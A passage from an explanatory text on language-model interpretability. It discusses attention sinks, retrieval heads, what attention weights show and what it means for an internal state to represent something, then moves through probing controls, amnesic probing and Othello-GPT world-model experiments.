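Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that they could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse. They trace sinks largely to the size of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. Their finding is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers one task and models made only of attention layers. Sinks are also not necessarily idle. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. A large weight on the first token is therefore ambiguous until someone examines that token's value vector.

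### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads seem to find information in a long text and pass it on. To identify these retrieval heads, Wenhao Wu and colleagues hid a short statement in a long document and asked the model about it. They looked for heads whose largest attention weight fell on a token of the hidden statement when the model wrote that same token. This method works when the model copies its answer from the text, but a model often has to answer in words that the relevant passage does not contain.

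Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score a head by what it adds to the answer. For each token j in the text, they compute

contribution of j = a_j (u · W v_j)

where a_j is the attention weight and v_j the value vector. The matrix W turns the head's output into a vector of the same size as the hidden state, and u is the vector from which the model computes the score of the correct answer token. A head gets a high score if its contributions come from the hidden statement more than from an equally long stretch of other text. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0 to the score of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A method based on weights would pick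 the wrong head.

To test the scores, they disabled the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by replacing each head's query with an average query. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads that Wu and colleagues' method ranked highest lowered the overlap only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. With the first set of 50 heads disabled, the model could still do arithmetic and recall which country a city is in, so the damage was fairly specific to finding information in the text.

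Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer but from other parts of the text, and performance barely changed. The size of a head's contribution therefore doesn't explain why disabling the chosen heads hurt performance. They also scored heads by weights alone, still comparing the hidden statement with the rest of the text. This worked about as well as the full score on two of the six models and worse on three. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, it found more important heads than the full score did when 20 or 50 heads were disabled. Weights thus help identify which heads retrieve, but less reliably than a score that includes the value vectors. The weights of the chosen heads also affect the answers, since replacing a head's query changes its weights and nothing else in that head.

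### Attention patterns as predictors

Attention weights can be informative even when they do not help produce the behaviour in question. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier partner. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. Training included no strings of this kind, so a model's training performance could not show which rule it would follow.

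Li and colleagues then looked at the weights on ordinary strings. In some models, a head's weights separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Some of these heads seem to carry out the rule, as a reader of heat maps would conclude. When Li and colleagues made all the weights in a model uniform, models with one type of these heads followed the rule less often. But models with the other, much more common type followed it more often, so heads of that type had made the models less likely to follow the rule, even though having one predicted that a model would follow it.

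Li and colleagues defend this use of weights by comparing it to genetics, where red hair can go along with a different tolerance of painkillers, though nobody thinks the hair is the cause. They call their position instrumentalist, meaning they judge an interpretation by whether its predictions come true, not by whether it describes the mechanism. Their inference avoids the equivocation because it doesn't rely on the claim that the model attended to anything. It requires other evidence instead, and to get it they needed hundreds of models that differed only in a few training settings and random starting points, and two rules they had defined in advance. They found a similar correlation in 79 models that turn English statements into questions, but acknowledge that the approach may be harder to apply to large models in ordinary use.

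### What a weight licenses one to say

The weight on "waste" in the film review directly shows only the share given to the hidden state at that word's position in the attention layer's weighted sum. In a transformer, it shows this for only one head. "The head attends to 'waste'" is harmless shorthand for this as long as nobody draws further conclusions from the word "attends".

To say that the position contributed to the verdict, a researcher also has to multiply the weight by the value vector and work out how the result affects the output, as Gema and colleagues do for answer tokens. Their formula covers only a head's direct effect on the score, and later layers may use the head's output in other ways. To test whether the verdict depended on the word itself, the researcher could replace "waste" with another word and run the model again. Replacing the word is safer than deleting it, because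 Xiao and colleagues' results with line breaks show that a model may need a token in a position without needing that particular token. If the verdict stays the same, the rest of the review may have been enough to determine it.

To support a claim that a pattern of attention weights predicts behaviour, researchers need to show that it does so repeatedly on other models or texts. Even then, they have shown only a correlation until someone intervenes on the weights.

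## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state of a network a representation of the input, whatever the network does with it next. As Yetman (2025) recounts in *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that anything causally between a network's input and its output now counts as a representation, a view he called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

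Philosophers usually use a stricter definition, in which a representation is an internal state that has the function of carrying content about something, and the content can be wrong. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they can't misrepresent it. If a drought year leaves no ring, the person counting the rings makes the mistake. A map, by contrast, can show a bridge where there is none. According to *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023), one of the few things philosophers working on the subject agree on is that representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation.

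An argument can use "representation" in the loose sense in its premise and in the strict sense in its conclusion. For example, someone might reason that a model's tenth layer contains a representation of the sentence "Paris is in Spain", so the model represents Paris as being in Spain. In the loose sense, the premise means only that the tenth layer contains a vector computed from the sentence, which doesn't show that the model represents Paris as being in Spain. Williams and colleagues note the looser usage, but presume that machine learning researchers chose the word because they assume the vectors have a representational function. That assumption needs evidence for each state.

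### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The vehicle of a street map is ink on paper, and its content is the layout of the streets. Accuracy is a property of the content, so faded ink doesn't by itself make a map inaccurate. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be the activation of a unit or a direction in activation space. The content might be dog heads, curves or fur, which are the examples in *What the hell is a representation anyway*.

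Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside the model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Iwan Williams argued in 2024 that this is an equivocation, and Williams and colleagues make the same criticism.

The double meaning does harm when a name leads people to accept a claim that no experiment has established. Suppose a direction is strongly active whenever a model processes a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers call it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". The name is harmless as a label for the vehicle, but it makes it easy to assume that the model represents the bridge, which is a claim about content. The evidence so far would also fit a direction that stands for large red bridges or for San Francisco.

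Once content and vehicle are separated, researchers can ask what a model represents, for instance whether it represents causal facts about the world or only patterns in the use of words. They can also ask which vehicles carry a given content, such as single neurons or directions spread over many neurons. Neuroscientists have not settled this second question for brains either. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that they often define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, chemical processes or other patterns.

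### Three levels

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing uses of "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must also use it. The paper does not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research.

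**Level 1: information.** A state r carries information about a thing s if knowing r reduces uncertainty about s. The amount is the mutual information

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about s, called its entropy, and H(s|r) is the uncertainty that remains once r is known. Any reliable statistical dependence is enough to establish a Level 1 claim. The retina easily qualifies as representing which object is in view. Information can't increase along a causal chain, so no later stage of vision can extract more about the cup from the light than the retina already carries.

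This permissive notion lets machine learning researchers study useful properties of hidden states, such as how much irrelevant detail they keep, without first arguing about what a representation is. But it also implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. And since mutual information is symmetric, fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire.

Level 1 does not give a state definite content either. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three. Level 1 also does not allow a state to misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who reaches to the left for an object on the right because they are wearing prism glasses that flip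 the image. The person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but its states carry just as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

**Level 2: usable information.** The retina's response to a cup changes with the cup's position, angle and lighting, and no simple rule separates the responses to cups from all others. A simple rule does work further along the visual pathway, in the inferotemporal cortex. Neurons there respond to an object's category regardless of its orientation, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. The stages in between put the information about the cup into a format that is easier to read, without adding any. At Level 2, this format distinguishes a region that represents object identity from one that does not.

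The usual evidence that a state carries usable information about a property is that a linear classifier can decode the property from the state. Researchers choose linear classifiers because a single neuron or network layer downstream could plausibly compute a similar weighted sum. So "usable" means usable by a particular decoder. For example, the signals from a person's retina are usable by the rest of their visual system, which works out from them what an object is.

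Level 2 supports explanations of how a system could perform a task, and it allows for misrepresentation. The fusiform face area is a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in exactly the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. At Level 1, the response indicates "a face or something that looks like one", which is true of the socket. But if the region's task is to find people, the response is a mistake.

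However, the researcher supplied the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat has to find its way through, but relevant if it might climb out. Level 2 gives no way to decide which description of the task is right. A state can also be relevant to the task and easy to decode even if the system doesn't use it at all.

Evidence that a system uses the information in a state usually comes from changing the state and observing the effects. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see face-like shapes, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Both findings support the claim that the brain uses activity in this region to represent faces.

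Causal influence alone is too weak a test. Damage to the retina stops people from recognising cups by sight, so by that standard the retina would again represent object identity. The effect has to fit the proposed content. Pressing on the eyeball makes people see patches of light, not cups, which suggests that the brain treats retinal signals as being about light. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about frogs. A stroke may disrupt a frog's hunting, but stimulating the right neurons could make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there, and only the second effect depends on what the neurons represent.

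At Level 3, researchers can trace a particular error to the state that caused it. When a hand closes on empty air, they look for a state that had the effects appropriate to a solid object. They may instead find that the state was accurate and the system misused it, so wrong behaviour doesn't prove that a representation is false. Baker and colleagues redescribe the prism glasses in this way: the information about the object's location is intact, but it guides the arm wrongly. In Yetman's parallel case, someone navigates Toronto with an accurate map turned the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

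Level 3 excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase someone has memorised by sound but does not yet understand. It can also fail to settle what a state represents. For example, neuroscientists have known since 1959 that certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving spots and drive the frog to snap, but whether those cells represent "frog food" or "small moving object" is still disputed.

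### What fixes the content

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes a state about one thing and not another. On an informational theory, a state represents what it reliably carries information about. This theory comes closest to the reasoning behind probes, and it has the same weaknesses as Level 1. If both faces and sockets trigger a state, the state reliably indicates "face or socket", so responding to a socket doesn't count as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A defender can reply that only the state's behaviour in normal conditions counts, but then has to say which conditions are normal without assuming that the state is about faces.

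According to structural theories, an internal state could represent things the way a map does. A map represents a city because the relations between its marks mirror the relations between places. If the distances between a model's vectors for European cities matched the distances between the cities, the vectors would form a kind of map. Error is easy to explain on this view, because one mark can be out of place while the rest are right.

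The standard difficulty is that structural correspondences are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, for any given structure, any collection with enough things in it has a set of relations with that structure. If we pair five books on a shelf with five cities, we can define a "distance" between books that matches the distances between the cities, but this doesn't make the books represent the cities.

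One solution is to count only the correspondences that a system exploits. Yetman accepts both correlations and structural correspondences as sources of information, but adds three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city, but also about the ink available where it was printed. Someone using the map to find their way does nothing related to ink, so for them the map does not represent ink.

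A third family of theories ties a state's content to its function. A part's function can mean what it causally contributes to a larger system, or the effect that explains why the part exists, as pumping blood explains why there are hearts. The second, historical meaning is the one that helps explain error, because a part can have a function it isn't performing. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and a state that natural selection or learning has shaped to detect faces fails to perform its function when it responds to an electrical socket.

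But evolutionary history is often consistent with more than one account of a state's function. The frog's cells helped its ancestors find food by responding to small, dark, moving things, which were mostly edible in their surroundings. A frog that snaps at a moving scrap of cardboard has misrepresented it if the cells represent food, but not if they represent small moving things. The theory explains how misrepresentation is possible but does not determine whether this is a case of it. It also implies that an exact duplicate of a frog, assembled by chance a moment ago, would represent nothing, although it would catch flies just as well.

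A language model's relevant history is its training. Much of that training rewards predicting text, and texts repeat many falsehoods. A state that helps a model continue a popular myth might be misrepresenting the world, or it might be correctly representing what people write. We can't use a historical theory to decide which without first arguing for one description of what training selected the state to do.

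### Decoding a brain region

Neuroscientists faced the gap between decoding and representing before interpretability researchers did. A functional MRI scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers train a classifier to tell from the pattern across a brain region's voxels what a person was looking at. If it succeeds, they often conclude that the region represents what the classifier decoded. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

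One argument for inferring what a brain region represents from what a classifier can decode there starts from the premise that if a region represents something by a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode that pattern. They plausibly do so by computing weighted sums, as a linear classifier does. So whatever a linear classifier can decode, the brain can decode too. This last step doesn't follow, because a classifier can use any difference between the experimental conditions, and the brain may not use the same one.

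In the clearest example, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Using decoding accuracy to measure representation would therefore wrongly suggest that V1, rather than V5/MT+, is the brain's motion centre. Later work found a bias in how V1 and neighbouring areas respond to different directions. This bias was absent from V5/MT+ and appears to explain the difference in accuracy.

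A failure to decode is equally hard to interpret. Researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain brain regions in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that those regions represent identity strongly.

Evidence from decoding is stronger when it is linked to behaviour. Nancy Kanwisher and two colleagues scanned people who were judging the shapes of objects. A classifier could decode the category of shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later region. In the later region alone, decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that the answers came from there. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that activity in V1 can also predict what people report, simply because later regions depend on V1. They find studies more promising when they predict behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns,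 though they say even these results do not suffice on their own. In one such result, people take less time to categorise an object when the pattern it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary.

Better stimuli can remove some of the uncertainty about what a classifier has picked up. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for the brain's representation of ripeness in apples. If half the apples are ripe and red, the other half are unripe and green, and a neural response tracks only colour, ripeness can still be decoded perfectly from the response. Their measure of sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), is then at its maximum of 1. If unripe red apples and ripe green ones are added until all four kinds are equally common, the same response carries no information about ripeness, and its sensitivity drops to 0. This control works only for alternatives that someone has thought of. To show that the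 brain uses the response, Pohl and colleagues look mainly to experiments that change it directly while the stimulus stays the same.

Not all of this carries over to language models. Researchers can record every hidden state exactly, so they don't have to worry about distortions from blurry scans. But a linear classifier trained on thousands of exact numbers can, if anything, pick up more differences, and the true and false statements it is trained on may differ in many ways other than truth.

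### What researchers mean by the word

Favela and Machery tested how researchers apply the concept of representation. They gave 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the brain activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

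An overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether this activity represented the faces, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to say that it "responds to", "processes" or "carries information about" them. The answers clustered around the middle, so the average was not the result of two opposing groups balancing out.

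Varying the descriptions had little effect on the responses, which were almost the same whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces and not also to houses, but for neuroscientists the effect was too small to be significant. Showing that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces did not measurably affect the use of "represents". When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the statement that it had misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as tree rings.

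The middling answers may also reflect missing evidence. A scientist who thinks of representation at Level 3 would want to know what happens when someone stimulates or damages the area. None of the descriptions included such an experiment, so "neither agree nor disagree" would be a sensible answer. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that Favela and Machery assume the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representational and non-representational kinds, when it may serve other purposes. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that the ambiguity can't be eliminated yet, because nobody knows how to achieve the goals scientists want the concept to serve.

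In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they use the word in their publications. Some said they think about actual use but publish on usable information, or think about usable information but publish on correlations. Nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits a familiar pattern in decoding papers, where the experiment shows that information is present and the word "represents" suggests that the system uses that information.

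## From what a probe can read to what a model represents

Interpretability researchers also have to show that a model uses the information they find in its states. They usually begin with a probe.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry information about parts of speech. The researcher takes sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the model, and records each word's hidden state at one layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states in most of the sentences and tests it on the rest. Repeating the procedure at other layers shows where parts of speech are easiest to read.

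For a question with two answers, such as whether a word is a noun, the usual choice is the logistic regression described earlier:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · h + b is 1.5 and p is 0.82, so the probe gives the word an 82% probability of being a noun. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries. With more than two labels, the probe computes one weighted sum per label, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

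Training lowers the probe's loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the loss to connect probes with mutual information. The expected loss is never smaller than the uncertainty that remains about the property once the hidden state is known, so

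I(property; h) ≥ H(property) − loss

If half the words are nouns, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun. A high score from a linear probe also shows that a weighted sum is enough to extract this information. A low score shows much less, because another classifier might have succeeded.

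A high probe score does not show that the model uses the property. The probe may have learned to do the task on its own, the labels may correlate with another property, or the model may contain the information without using it.

### When the probe learns the task

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of words, provided the hidden states distinguish one word from another. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. "Cat" might always have tag 17, whatever the sentence. A probe can predict such tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, and tested two probes on ELMo, an early language model.

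| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the non-linear probe does almost as well on meaningless ones. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and so to memorise its tag.

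Their control assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after a probing method scored 74% on random tags even though it had looked selective by another test. A random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states do carry information about the word. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, adds that it is unclear how to extend the control from words to whole sentences. It also reports the argument that the most powerful probe available should be used because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That makes sense for measuring the amount of information, but a simple probe is better for measuring how easy it is to extract.

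Researchers still use control tasks, but they now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for ranking every positive case above every negative one. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were detecting something besides position.

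### When the label coincides with something else

A probe can have high selectivity without reading the property it is meant to detect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose most nouns in the test sentences follow "the" or "a", and few other words do. A probe for nouns that reads only the preceding word would score well on the real tags and badly on random ones, so it would count as selective.

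As with the ripe and unripe apples, researchers need examples that have one property without the other, such as nouns without an article and adjectives after "the". Harding recommends running experiments on such inputs too. Shuffling labels within a position similarly helps control for position.

### When the information is idle

A model's hidden states can contain information that is useless for its task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for a linguistic property, so the property could not help the model with its task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's hidden states.

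Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property and checking whether the model did worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, and then removed the direction w it had found from every hidden state:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The new state h′ has no component along w, which makes that classifier useless. Another classifier may still work along a different direction, so they repeated the step until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. To check that the damage came from losing this particular property, they compared it with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

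They applied the method to BERT's final hidden states and had the model predict the words of a sentence. In the runs below, the input included each word to be predicted, so accuracy was about 94% before they removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
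| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

Probes could read where phrases start, but BERT predicted words equally well after this information was removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for word prediction, although six is a small sample. The experiment tested only the last step of the computation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When the words to be predicted were hidden, removing the information about phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

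Their removal method is now outdated. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study and had to remove 765 directions to erase the 45 parts of speech. Removing 765 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy even more, so the drop was no longer evidence that BERT used parts of speech.

Newer methods remove far less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by subtracting the average state of all other words from the average state of words with that label. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but much of the original damage probably came from losing other information. LEACE, another method, gave similar results and provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the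 property, though a model might still use a non-linear trace of it.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original result is still fairly safe, because the old method's fault was that it removed too much, and in this case even that did no harm.

Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov cites a 2018 study that used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states, after which the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Belinkov therefore advises researchers to match their checks to their claims, and to intervene on the hidden states if they want to claim that the model uses a property.

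### Harding's conditions

Harding combines these experiments into a test of whether a model represents something. The test is meant for claims that explain a model's behavior. For example, BERT might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and one explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes three conditions that such a claim should meet, each with its own experiment.

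| Condition | Experiment | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the states carry information about the property | Train a probe | The probe succeeds on new examples |
| Use: the model uses that information for the task | Change a state so that probes become less certain about the property, but not about others | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: a state can be wrong about the property | Change a suspect state so that probes report the true label, and leave other properties alone | The output improves in the expected way |

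Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, the expected effect of removing that information is to bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" might also make the output worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model represents grammatical number. For the waltzes sentence, the third experiment changes the state so that probes detect a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

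Under this definition, "the model represents number" is a testable claim about both the model's states and its behaviour, but no one can run the experiments perfectly. Harding wants each change to affect every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the model's later layers read the property, and researchers can train only a sample of such probes. They also cannot check that every other property has stayed the same. Harding allows that if two properties always change together, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents.

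Yetman objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Yetman also thinks a test for representation need not include misrepresentation, because a state's accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure. A system can fail with an accurate state, like the traveller in Toronto who holds a correct map the wrong way round. Even if Yetman is right, correcting the state is still a useful experiment, because it can show whether a model failed because its state was wrong or because it misused an accurate one. A correction helps only in the first case, since an accurate state leaves nothing to correct.

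### Othello-GPT

The most thorough attempt to show that a model represents what a probe can read from it uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position.

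In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received only lists of moves, with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

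They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that these non-linear probes computed the board themselves. Li and colleagues' results partly answer it, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on the random network. The probe could not compute the board from just any trace of the moves, so training must have put something useful into the hidden states.

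To find out whether the model used this information, they changed the hidden states. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the state in small steps until the probe reported black. Later layers partly undid the change, so they repeated it at each layer from the fourth onwards. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On positions that could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the legal moves for those positions, so the result is strong evidence that it computes moves from something that works like a board.

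These results fit Harding's conditions well. The probe shows that the model's activations carry information about the board, and the altered predictions show that the model uses it. Since the legal moves depend on many squares, the low error count also suggests that changing one square left most others intact. Li and colleagues also deliberately induced misrepresentation by making the model predict moves for a board that differed from the real one. They did not test whether correcting a state repairs the mistakes the model makes without intervention, which are very rare.

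### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe could read the labels almost perfectly.

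| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when the current player is white. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

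colour = m × t

A linear probe computes weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. If the hidden states contain m and t separately, a linear probe can find the empty squares, about 53% of the total, but has to guess the colours of the rest. Getting half of those right would give an accuracy of about 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues observed. A non-linear probe can multiply m and t. The worry about Li and colleagues' probes was therefore partly justified, because they probably helped turn "mine" and "yours" into colours, but they did not work out the whole board.

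*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels and points out that they suit the task because a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to find legal moves. Black and white labels seemed natural to the researchers because those are the colors people see on an Othello board.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the board by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden states. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. But this does not show that "mine" and "yours" are the right labels, because when it is black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black, so both descriptions predict the same new moves.

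Other evidence favours the new labels. Some of the model's attention heads give weight only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. A more direct test would change only the model's record of whose turn it is. The model's predictions should stay the same if it stores each disc as mine or yours, but switch to the other player's legal moves if it stores colours.

Nanda and colleagues see the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model in this case. They also doubt that there is always one correct set of labels. Suppose a neuron in a physics model computes the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher may call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. Both describe the same neuron, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural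 feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". The choice is less arbitrary for Othello-GPT because the rules of the game give a reason to prefer one description.

Some methods use no labels at first. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without supervision. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect rule violations in Othello-GPT, combines linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels to find recurring directions in the hidden states. Researchers still have to interpret those directions afterward, which again raises the problem of choosing labels.

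The model's representation of the board also does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the order given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also uses simpler rules once few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changes the model's predictions at this stage, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

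Nanda and colleagues describe their intervention as making the model "believe in an altered board state". That is, they changed the model's hidden states, and the model then predicted moves for a different board. This shows that the hidden states affect what the model does, which Azaria and Mitchell could not show with their probe. Whether this amounts to belief depends on what else belief requires.

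### When a network has a world model

Papers on Othello-GPT often say that it has a "world model", a phrase that researchers use in several senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into a hidden state. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

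g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function φ simplifies the world, and g reads the result from the hidden state. For Othello-GPT, w is the game, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the board, and g is a linear probe. In practice, g's output only has to match φ(w) approximately. If g didn't have to be simple, the definition would be empty, because g could do all the computation, like a probe that learns the task.

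The definition still lets in trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions:

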